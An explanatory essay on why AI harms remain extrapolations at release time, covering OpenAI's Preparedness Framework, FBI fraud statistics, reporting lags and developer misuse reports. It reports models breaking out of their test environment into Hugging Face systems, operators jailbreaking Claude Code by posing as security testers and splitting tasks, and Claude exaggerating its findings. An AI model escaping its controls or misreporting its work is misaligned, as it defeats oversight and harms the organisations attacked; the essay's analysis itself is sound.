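# Why even amplified AI harms are hypothetical at the moment of a release decision

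## The release decision and the contrast between measured and speculative harms

A release decision is the choice of whether to make a new AI model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, face this choice with every new model and have to judge what harm it could do once outsiders can use it. Writers on AI risk commonly treat fraud and cybercrime as measured harms, because police and companies already record and quantify them, and catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack with an AI model's help, as speculative, because it has not happened.

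Sorting harms into measured and speculative makes sense for models that people already use, but less clearly for a model that nobody outside the company has used, since no crime figures reflect its use yet. Whoever decides on its release has to infer its effects on both fraud and biological terrorism from other evidence.

### Who decides, and on which documents

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model before release and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of skill at which OpenAI thinks the risk of severe harm rises meaningfully. If the automated tests leave the group unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as probing by human experts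 or laboratory studies by outside testers.

A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, requests more testing of the safeguards, or proposes different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

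A developer has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the rest of the document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI publishes test results for its frontier models in a "system card" and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones. It also reserves some abilities for vetted users, through a cyber-defence programme called Daybreak and a life-science model called Rosalind.

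When the advisory group judges whether safeguards suffice, it considers the model's capability level, the threat model, the safeguards themselves, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It cannot consider a record of crimes that people have committed with the new model, because the model has not been released yet.

### Amplified and novel harm

An amplified harm already happens without the new model, but the model could make it more frequent, cheaper to commit, or larger. In one kind of investment fraud, for example, a swindler befriends a stranger online, shows them a trading site with invented profits, and disappears with their deposits. People ran this scheme long before chatbots existed. A better model could write the messages in the victim's language and keep hundreds of conversations going at once, so the same gang could defraud more people.

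A novel harm has not yet happened, and existing tools could not bring it about. The usual example is a novice who makes a biological weapon. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers this case. A model crosses it by giving someone with only a basic technical background enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat. The harm can be novel even if the pathogen is old, because such a person could not have produced it before.

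Three quantities describe what a release does to an amplified harm. The baseline is the amount of the harm that occurs, or would occur, without the new model. The multiplier is the factor by which releasing the model changes the baseline. The marginal effect is the difference the release makes:

marginal effect = baseline × (multiplier − 1)

Suppose, with invented figures, that investment fraud costs a country $5 billion a year without the new model and $5.5 billion with it. The multiplier is 1.1 and the marginal effect is $0.5 billion. If the multiplier is exactly 1, the marginal effect is zero, however large the existing losses are. The baseline includes whatever criminals already gain from earlier models, so it changes each time any company releases a model. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors have built a framework around this marginal effect, which they call marginal risk.

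The formula doesn't work for a novel harm because the baseline is zero, and zero times any multiplier is zero. Instead, one has to estimate directly how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

Uplift, which is easy to confuse with the multiplier, is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they had before. It describes a person's performance on a particular task, while the multiplier applies to losses across a whole society. A swindler who writes messages twice as fast has a large uplift in writing, but may steal very little more if the hard part is getting the money out of the bank.

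### The contrast in its strongest form

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a research synthesis with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some risks at the frontier of AI are "already materialising, with documented harms", while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and from cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other harms, especially those that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

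A strong version of the contrast holds that fraud and a biological attack by an AI-assisted novice differ in kind, and that a decision-maker should trust the figures for fraud far more than any figure for the attack. Fraud leaves victims, bank records and court files, and investigators can interview perpetrators to find out which tools they used. A forecaster who predicts next year's fraud losses will learn next year how wrong the prediction was, and can adjust. For the biological attack, there are no cases to study and nobody knows whether it will ever occur. A forecaster who gives it a chance of one in a thousand may never find out whether one in ten was closer.

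Even for models already in use, though, the contrast overstates how well harms have been measured. Bengio and colleagues also write that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and similar crimes "remains limited". The two statements are consistent if the robust evidence shows that these harms happen and the limited data concern their extent. Working out a marginal effect requires knowing that extent.

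### Five criteria, and two meanings of "measurable"

OpenAI keeps its closest watch on what it calls Tracked Categories, currently biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI treats a capability this way if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
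3. Severe: the harm reaches the threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could currently bring about the outcome, as described, with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can undo it.

In a footnote to the same pages, the company writes that experience with past deployments is an important source of information about existing risks, while for net-new risks, significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that "have never been realized". This repeats the contrast between risks that have a record and risks that don't. But past deployments are deployments of earlier models, so for both kinds of risk there is no record yet for the model being released.

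This text is version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and it appears still to be in force in late November 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Announcing it on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named its model Astra the first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. By the end of September, the company was working on a separate framework for safety documentation during training, according to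 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The second criterion shows that "measurable" has two senses, which the everyday contrast does not distinguish. It can refer to counted harm, which somebody has recorded after it happened, or to tested capability, which is what a model can do in a test before release. OpenAI's criterion concerns tested capability, so a harm that has had no victims can satisfy it. For example, domain experts wrote the company's biological tests, which cover five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release of the agent. These tests produce scores even though no novice has made such a weapon.

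Conversely, people have long manipulated public opinion, so there is plenty of history to draw on. But OpenAI writes that many of the risks from harmful manipulation "are best addressed through" measures such as monitoring after deployment, rather than through tests of the model beforehand. Sorting harms by tested capability may therefore class biological weapons as measurable and influence campaigns as speculative.

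The fourth criterion also blurs the line between amplified and novel harm. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if existing tools could not produce it as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so a large enough amplification qualifies. Investment fraud in general does not qualify, but two people defrauding a million victims in a month, for a few dollars each, probably would, because no pair of swindlers could do that with the tools of 2021. Whether the harm is old or new depends on how specifically one describes it and how large the multiplier turns out to be.

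OpenAI's two capability levels follow the same logic. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of version 2, describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. The High level for cybersecurity includes automating and scaling attacks that criminals already carry out. A framework for new risks can therefore cover amplified harm if the harm is large enough. Ordinary fraud probably falls outside it for other reasons, since a single case is far below the severity threshold and courts and banks can sometimes return the money.

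An outcome that 2025 models already made possible is net new compared with the tools of 2021, but it is part of the baseline for measuring the marginal effect of a model released in 2027. A company can therefore correctly classify a harm as net new and also correctly find that its next model adds almost nothing to it.

### Why a release decision always rests on extrapolation

Extrapolation here means inferring what a new model will cause from evidence about other models or settings. There is a short argument that every release decision depends on it.

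1. Counted harm from AI comes from models that people already use.
2. At the moment of a release decision, outsiders have not yet used the model in question.
3. Therefore none of the counted harm is harm from that model.
4. Therefore any estimate of the harm that its release will cause is an extrapolation.

These steps don't depend on the type of harm, so the conclusion applies to fraud as much as to biological weapons. It is consistent with the inputs OpenAI says it draws on before deployment, which are tests of the model, outside research, market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". The tests are run on the model being considered for release, but not in the setting where people will use it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the resulting problem that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the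 real world.

The second step is open to dispute. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's models, chiefly a research model that the company did not plan to release, got around the controls on their test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A model can evidently do measurable harm before its release. But the models did this themselves during an evaluation, so the incident provides little evidence about how many people would use such a model to defraud pensioners. A company can also release a model to a small group first, which provides some direct evidence for the later decision to admit everyone else. If that group consists of vetted security researchers, however, their use of the model provides little evidence about fraud.

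Slow statistics are part of the reason AI harms are hypothetical at the moment of a release decision, so better statistics would only partly solve the problem. The reporting lag is the time between a harmful event and the publication of a figure that includes it. Suppose an agency publishes its total for the previous calendar year every April (the FBI's yearly totals for internet crime are similar). A fraud from January then enters the public record fifteen months later, and one from December four months later. Companies release several models in such a period, so the figure covers a mixture of older ones. Monthly publication would help a great deal, and so would a question about AI use on the complaint form.

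If the lag fell to zero and every fraud entered the statistics the minute it happened, the agency would have a perfect record of fraud up to the moment of a release decision. The record would still contain nothing about the new model, because nobody outside its developer would have used it. Faster reporting would give decision-makers better data to extrapolate from and reveal mistakes sooner after release, but they would still have to infer the new model's effects from those of existing models.

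### Two meanings of "hypothetical"

A critic can answer that this argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "hypothetical", which can mean either "not yet caused by this model" or "never caused by anything". Fraud committed with an unreleased model is hypothetical only in the first sense, while a novice's biological weapon is hypothetical in both. The critic therefore denies that the two harms are equally hypothetical, just as next winter's influenza is less hypothetical than a disease no doctor has ever seen.

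The objection is a good one, and it shows that the two harms are not in exactly the same position. We can assume that people want to commit fraud, that victims pay, and that criminals can get the money out. Every comparable step is open to doubt in the case of a novice's weapon. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hinder people who seek such weapons.

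The decision depends on the harm the release would add to the baseline, which the objection does not address. Estimating that added harm requires the multiplier. If the baseline is again the invented $5 billion of fraud a year, a multiplier of 1.02 means the release adds $100 million a year, and a multiplier of 1.4 means it adds $2 billion. Even a well-documented baseline is compatible with both answers. The baseline does still indicate the rough scale of the harm. Few people would believe a forecast that one release will multiply all investment fraud by a hundred within a year, whereas two informed people can give probabilities of a catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

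### How much evidence to demand before acting

If all the estimates are extrapolations, somebody has to decide how good an extrapolation must be before a company withholds a model or a government intervenes. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

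Some participants in the debate want strong evidence of harm before AI is restricted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this demand in the title *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Serious arguments support this position. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and without some requirement of evidence, policy would follow whichever one was imagined most vividly. Restrictions also do harm, since they keep a useful tool from doctors and programmers as well as from criminals. And a precaution against an event that never occurs is hard to evaluate, because its supporters can always say that it worked.

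*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the opposing worry. The case against a high bar for evidence is easy to make for novel harms. If evidence means counted harm, a catastrophe becomes a reason to act only after it has happened, and OpenAI's fifth criterion identifies the harms for which that is too late. The two camps are not entirely separate. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

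The numbered argument above is a problem for the strictest version of the high bar, for fraud as well. A rule that a company may restrict a model only on evidence of harm from that model would permit every first release without conditions, since such evidence cannot exist beforehand. Hardly anybody wants that rule, and a sensible defender of strict standards will accept evidence from earlier models, tests and experiments, but will ask for more and better evidence. Both sides then accept extrapolation, and disagree about how good it must be and who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is thin.

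Developers already assign that burden differently from one harm to another. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. OpenAI likewise writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. For manipulation, however, it relies mostly on monitoring after release. That difference may well be justified, since a pandemic is irreversible and a single influence campaign usually is not. But it means that the biological harm, which has no record, gets heavier scrutiny before release than manipulation, which has a long one.

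## What fraud and cybercrime statistics count, and when they appear

Internet fraud has one of the longest records among the harms that AI could amplify. Americans have been able to report it to one office, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), since May 2000. Every spring, IC3 publishes totals for the previous calendar year. The latest report, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), includes a separate count of complaints that mention AI, so it is useful for examining what data on past harm can contribute to a release decision.

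### How a complaint becomes a figure

A complaint starts with a form on the centre's website. IC3 advises victims to keep receipts and emails and to provide details of the payment and any bank accounts, websites or phone numbers the criminal used. Giving an age is optional. Analysts then review complaints "as appropriate", in the FBI's words, and assign a crime type and an adjusted loss. They convert foreign currency into dollars where possible and try to count a loss only once when the same victim complains twice.

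A complaint can have only one crime type. If a scammer poses as a man's girlfriend online and persuades him to send his savings to a fake trading site, he has suffered both romance fraud and investment fraud, but his loss will be counted under only one.

The totals therefore count what victims report, after some checking by analysts, rather than convictions or even confirmed crimes. The FBI warns that they reflect one point in time and may change as investigations proceed.

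For 2025 the centre recorded 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The rows in its table of crime types add up to only 768,452 complaints, which leaves almost a quarter without a type, and the appendices on definitions and data don't explain why. Those rows still cover about 97 per cent of the losses.

### Who loses money, and to which schemes

Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, about two-fifths of all reported losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account and diverts a payment, came second at $3 billion. Fake technical support came third at $2.1 billion.

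Most of the investment losses, some $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency schemes. The FBI attributes these largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. This affects the multiplier, because replacing unpaid workers with a chatbot saves a gang little unless the chatbot is more persuasive or lets the gang hold many more conversations at once. Developers can't tell from the loss figures whether either is true, but they can see which scheme to worry about most.

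Older people lose the most. According to IC3, people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints and lost $7.7 billion, 37 per cent of the total. They lost an average of $38,500 per complaint, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000. People under 20 filed 31,254 complaints and lost $67 million.

Dollar totals understate the harm to young people. In sextortion, a criminal obtains sexual images of somebody and threatens to publish them. People under 20 made 11,316 submissions about it in 2025, with recorded losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 each. A model that made sextortion twice as common among teenagers would barely change the national total for losses.

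The baseline was also growing quickly before chatbots became popular. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of about 64 and 49 per cent. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Over the next three years, losses rose by between 21 and 33 per cent a year. Cryptocurrency, reporting habits and police work all changed over the same years, so we can't conclude from these figures that chatbots slowed fraud or that they caused all of the later increase. For the same reason, we can't use year-to-year growth to estimate the multiplier.

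### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI attached a new descriptor, "AI Related", to 22,364 of the 2025 complaints (2.2 per cent), with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of all losses). A descriptor labels the medium or tool the criminal used, and is available only after somebody has selected a crime type. The FBI's full definition of "AI Related" is "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)."

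Many victims can't tell whether AI wrote the messages they received, so the AI label misses some cases. It also seems to cover complaints about shares in a fake AI company, even if the fraudster wrote every message without AI. Gangs that did use AI might have stolen the same money without it.

No table or definition in the report records which model the criminal used. The section on AI mentions "chat generators", voice cloning and synthetic video, which are kinds of tool rather than products. The FBI is hardly to blame for this gap, because a victim defrauded through a messaging app has no way of knowing what software the criminal used. The $893 million therefore covers every AI system that criminals used during 2025, whatever its age or developer. A company couldn't use this figure to find out whether its last model had increased fraud.

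Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the AI losses. The average loss is about $145,000 in investment complaints that mention AI, against $118,500 in all investment complaints. AI may help swindlers take more from each victim, or people who have lost more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. The published tables can't separate the two explanations.

The AI count also has discrepancies. Its rows by crime type cover only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, even though the label requires a crime type. The report also gives two different figures for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI section lists 7,623 complaints with $659 million in losses, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712 with $742 million. The count still has some use, but quoting its total to the last dollar overstates its precision.

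The AI count also can't be compared with earlier years, because IC3 did not use the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024. If the count rises in the next report, criminals may have used AI more, or victims may have become quicker to suspect it.

Another American count comes from the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs to receive reports of child sexual exploitation. Reports connected to generative AI rose about 85-fold, from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). But these tips don't each represent a separate victim or image, and many don't establish what part AI played, so the 85-fold rise doesn't measure how much AI multiplied the harm.

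### Losses that nobody reports

IC3 counts only the complaints it receives. An unknown number of victims never report the crime, according to CyberScoop. Some are ashamed, some assume the police can't help, and some never discover they were cheated.

Undercounting of losses is worst for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses totalling $32 million, or about $9,000 each. That is less than half the average for all complaints, although manufacturers and healthcare organisations were among the main targets. The FBI calls the loss rate "artificially low" because the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, time, files and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring outside experts to repair the damage. The FBI also notes that some organisations report no loss figure, and that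 the total excludes cases reported directly to its field offices.

The FBI's AI tables list 16 ransomware complaints and zero losses. The method misses most of what ransomware costs, so the zero is no evidence about whether AI has helped ransomware gangs. This gap matters for a release decision because cyberattacks on companies and public services are closer than romance scams to the severe harm that OpenAI's cybersecurity category is about. The FBI's loss figures for these attacks are among its weakest.

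The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including unreported losses, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group also estimates losses of $80.7 billion to crimes involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion to fraud that uses AI. All three estimates are about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figures, so the federation appears to have multiplied each figure by the same number. That would assume that victims report about 14% of their losses, whatever the crime.

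If so, the $6.3 billion figure includes any errors in the FBI's label, so it is not a second measurement of AI fraud. It also depends on the assumption that victims of AI fraud report as often as other victims. They may well report less often, since a more effective scam may leave more people unaware that they were scammed.

The uncertainty about the total carries over to the marginal effect. Suppose everyone agreed that a new model would multiply losses from all online crime by 1.02. The release would add about $0.4 billion a year if the baseline is reported losses, and about $3 billion if it is the federation's estimate. The baseline for fraud, which is supposed to be the well-measured part of the calculation, is therefore uncertain by a factor of seven, though nobody doubts that it is at least in the tens of billions of dollars.

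Under-reporting distorts trends less than totals. If victims report the same share of their losses every year, the measured growth rate is correct even though the total is far too low. But a publicity campaign or a simpler reporting form would raise that share, and the statistics would then show an increase in fraud that had not happened.

### Nine months on average

The FBI published its report on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. A fraud committed on 1 January 2025 therefore entered the public record after 460 days, or about 15 months. One committed on 31 December took 96 days, a little over three months. If frauds are spread evenly over the year, the average reporting lag is 278 days, about nine months. The same sum works for any regular series:

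average lag = half the length of the period covered + delay after the period ends

For the FBI report, the first part of the lag is 182 days and the second is 96. Because the figures cover a whole year, the average lag would have been six months even if the FBI had published its totals on New Year's Day.

The calculation also assumes that victims complain on the day of the crime. Victims of cryptocurrency investment schemes typically discover the fraud when they try to withdraw their money, and by then they may have been paying in for months. The real lag for this type of fraud, the most expensive, is therefore longer than nine months.

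The figures keep ageing after publication. On 29 October 2026, IC3's home page still presented the 2025 report as its most recent, beside a chart that ended in 2024. By then, the average fraud in the report was about 16 months old. If the next edition comes out on the same date in 2027, the average fraud in the 2025 report will be 21 months old just before then. A company that makes release decisions throughout the year will use annual figures for events that happened, on average, 15 months earlier.

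New models appear much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a capabilities index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Four models set new records on it between the end of 2025 and the report's publication: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. The frauds in the report happened before any of these models were released to the public, so even on the day it came out, the report could not show the effects of the two latest rounds of record-setting releases.

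The lead on this index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The average reporting lag is almost six times as long, and even the shortest lag, for a fraud committed on New Year's Eve, is about twice as long.

This comparison assumes that fraudsters use the leading model, which may not be true. Writing a convincing love letter doesn't take the best model, and a gang may prefer an older one that is cheap, has weak safeguards or runs on its own computers. If most fraudsters are a year behind the frontier, last year's fraud figures are a better guide to next year's fraud than the turnover of leading models suggests. IC3 doesn't record which model was used, so nobody can tell from its data how far behind fraudsters are.

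### Other series and faster ones

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also collects consumers' fraud reports. It recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, according to AARP, the American association for older people. That is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both agencies rely on victims to come forward, and some victims will have complained to both. The FTC updates its public data quarterly, so part of the record appears sooner.

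Britain has two series that don't depend on victims reporting to the authorities. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime in the previous twelve months, so it picks up frauds that nobody reported. The Office for National Statistics publishes new results every quarter, but each release normally covers a full year of interviews, and somebody interviewed at the start of that year may describe a fraud from almost a year before. Some of the incidents are therefore close to two years old by the end of the interview year.

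UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, takes its figures from banks and other payment companies. It usually publishes a full-year report in the spring and a half-year update in the autumn. If an update on January to June comes out in October, the average lag is about six or seven months, compared with nine for the FBI. Banks record what left an account and where it went, so their loss figures are more reliable than a victim's memory. They know less about how the criminal won the victim's trust, the part of a fraud where a language model is most likely to help.

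If the FBI published quarterly totals with its current delay of 96 days, the average lag would be about 142 days. Monthly totals published after 30 days would cut this to about 45 days, just under the seven weeks for which the median model stays in the lead. There is no obvious technical obstacle to this, since IC3 receives almost 3,000 complaints a day and already uses them to help banks freeze stolen money in time. However, monthly totals are noisier, and the FBI's analysts would have less time to correct losses and remove duplicates. Decision-makers would still often find a rough figure from last month more useful than a careful one from last year, particularly if they wanted to see whether fraud jumped after a release.

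*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) announces a data insight on newly disclosed software vulnerabilities. Counts of these vulnerabilities might offer a faster signal of cyberattacks, but they measure flaws that an attacker could use rather than crimes. The count also rises when defenders use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, so an increase could be good news.

The FBI's fastest material is the public warnings it issues during the year about particular schemes. On 3 July 2025 it warned of fake investment clubs on social media, and on 5 December of criminals who alter photographs to convince a family that they have kidnapped a relative. These warnings can appear long before the annual report and describe how a scheme works in more detail than a row in a table, but they contain no totals, such as the number of people harmed. The FBI also usually can't identify the AI model behind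 a fake photograph or a false friendship. AI developers are better placed to do so because they can examine what their own customers asked for, but they mostly publish accounts of individual cases.

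## Reports of individual misuse cases, and correction after release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on AI misuse they have caught, describing who was behind each operation and what they asked the model to do. People deciding whether to release a model can learn more about how criminals use AI from these reports than from loss totals, and the reports usually appear sooner. But they are almost entirely about models that people already use.

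### How investigators find misuse

A developer's search for misuse often starts with classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of forbidden use and can block them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

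Other investigations start with a tip or a search. A project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's staff searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Once they have a lead, investigators look for related accounts, such as those that log in through the same servers, and ban them together.

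Security firms usually start with the victim's computers or the malicious software. Google can also start with the AI model, because it runs the Gemini models as well as owning Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Their code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score, so Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Google did not believe the model was Gemini and did not name another.

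Occasionally, an outside analyst can tell which model a malicious program uses because the model's name is in its code. One example is PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and carries out the taps and swipes that the model returns.

Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Anthropic can often see people prepare an influence campaign, but once the material leaves Claude, it has to rely on other platforms and public reporting to learn whether anybody read the posts.

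### An espionage campaign and a network of dating apps

The best-known case is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to GTG-1002, which it describes as a group sponsored by the Chinese state. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

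The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

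The most detailed fraud case, GTG-15001, involves an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude playing invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 90 for each person. Users paid for the conversations with coins they bought in the app.

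The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, tasks Claude could not do. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send, and a third model produced pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. Anthropic does not say how much money the users lost.

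OpenAI has described several similar schemes. The June edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers a "task scam", probably run from Cambodia, in which victims do small online jobs and then have to pay to withdraw their supposed earnings. The October 2025 edition describes a scam network, also apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) begins its list of cases with romance scams. In each of these frauds, criminals added AI to an existing scheme, as one would expect of an amplified harm.

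Anthropic draws the same conclusion about hacking. The cyber operations in its September 2026 report relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and fake emails, and none depended on an entirely new technique. However, they needed less work from skilled people than before.

### How long the reports take

The table gives four dates for each of four Anthropic cases. The two biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The table includes these two cases because Anthropic named the models involved, which it did not do for the espionage or dating-app cases. Anthropic announced the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. The other three cases appeared on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

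| Case | Model released | Misuse began | Misuse detected | Case published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (GTG-1002) | Model not named | Not stated | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Model not named | Not stated, active in April 2026 | April 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Planning of bird flu experiments | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Not stated, lasted several weeks | May 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
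| Grant application on poxviruses | Claude Opus 5, June or July 2026 | Not stated, no later than August 2026 | By the end of August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |

Anthropic published the espionage case about two months after detecting it, the dating apps case after 4 to 5.5 months, and the bird flu research case after 3 to 4.5 months. It published the poxvirus case the fastest. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, lists Opus 4.8 among its latest public models, so Opus 5 must have come out later. The public therefore learned of a worrying use of Opus 5 within 100 days of its release.

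The formula for the average lag of annual statistics also works for these reports. Anthropic's September report covers nine months and came out ten days after they ended. If Anthropic shut down the operations at an even rate, the average lag is about 147 days. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and appeared on 12 February, which gives an average of about 89 days. Both lags are shorter than the FBI's average of 278 days.

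These lags are not fully comparable. The FBI's lag starts at the crime, while Anthropic's starts when it stopped an operation that could have been going on for months. No row in the column for when misuse began has an exact date. The calculation also leaves out cases that nobody detects, so the true average delay between misuse and its discovery is longer by an unknown amount.

The bird flu case shows another reason published cases may lag behind the newest models. The researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Sonnet 4 was about a year old when Anthropic discovered the activity. Better safeguards on new models can push misuse towards old ones, and reports of that misuse then provide little information about what the new models could do without those safeguards.

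### What can be learned from a case

A case report can establish that a type of misuse happens. Before November 2025, someone could reasonably doubt that a language model would carry out most of a real espionage operation. The GTG-1002 case settled that question, if one trusts Anthropic's account, which rests largely on records that only Anthropic holds. Outside confirmation is valuable because companies have reasons both to play down the harm their products do and to advertise how capable those products are.

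A detailed case can also show what still limits the criminals. The dating studio needed paid workers because Claude could not appear on a live video call, so a company about to release a model with convincing live video should worry more about this kind of fraud than a company releasing a model that only writes slightly better messages. This is still extrapolation, but from a known obstacle rather than a general sense that better models are more dangerous.

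Case reports cannot show how common a misuse is. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse." A company that describes ten cases may have found a thousand, and the number it finds depends on how many investigators it employs. Some customers also use services that store no record of their requests, which leaves investigators little to examine. If the next report describes twice as many cases, the reason could be more misuse, better detection or a decision to include more of the cases found.

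The reports also don't show what would have happened without the model. The group behind GTG-1002 was well resourced and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so it could presumably have attacked some of the same targets without AI. Anthropic does try to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. That is closer to a multiplier for a single group than to an improvement on a single task. But Anthropic has no second group that attacked the same targets without Claude, so it relies on what its investigators think such work used to require.

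The effect of the next model is even harder to infer, because it depends on the multiplier for a model that was not used in the case. Suppose a gang used last year's model to write all of its messages, and the new model writes them slightly better. The old case is consistent with the gang stealing no more than before, and also with it now being able to fool a much more cautious group of victims.

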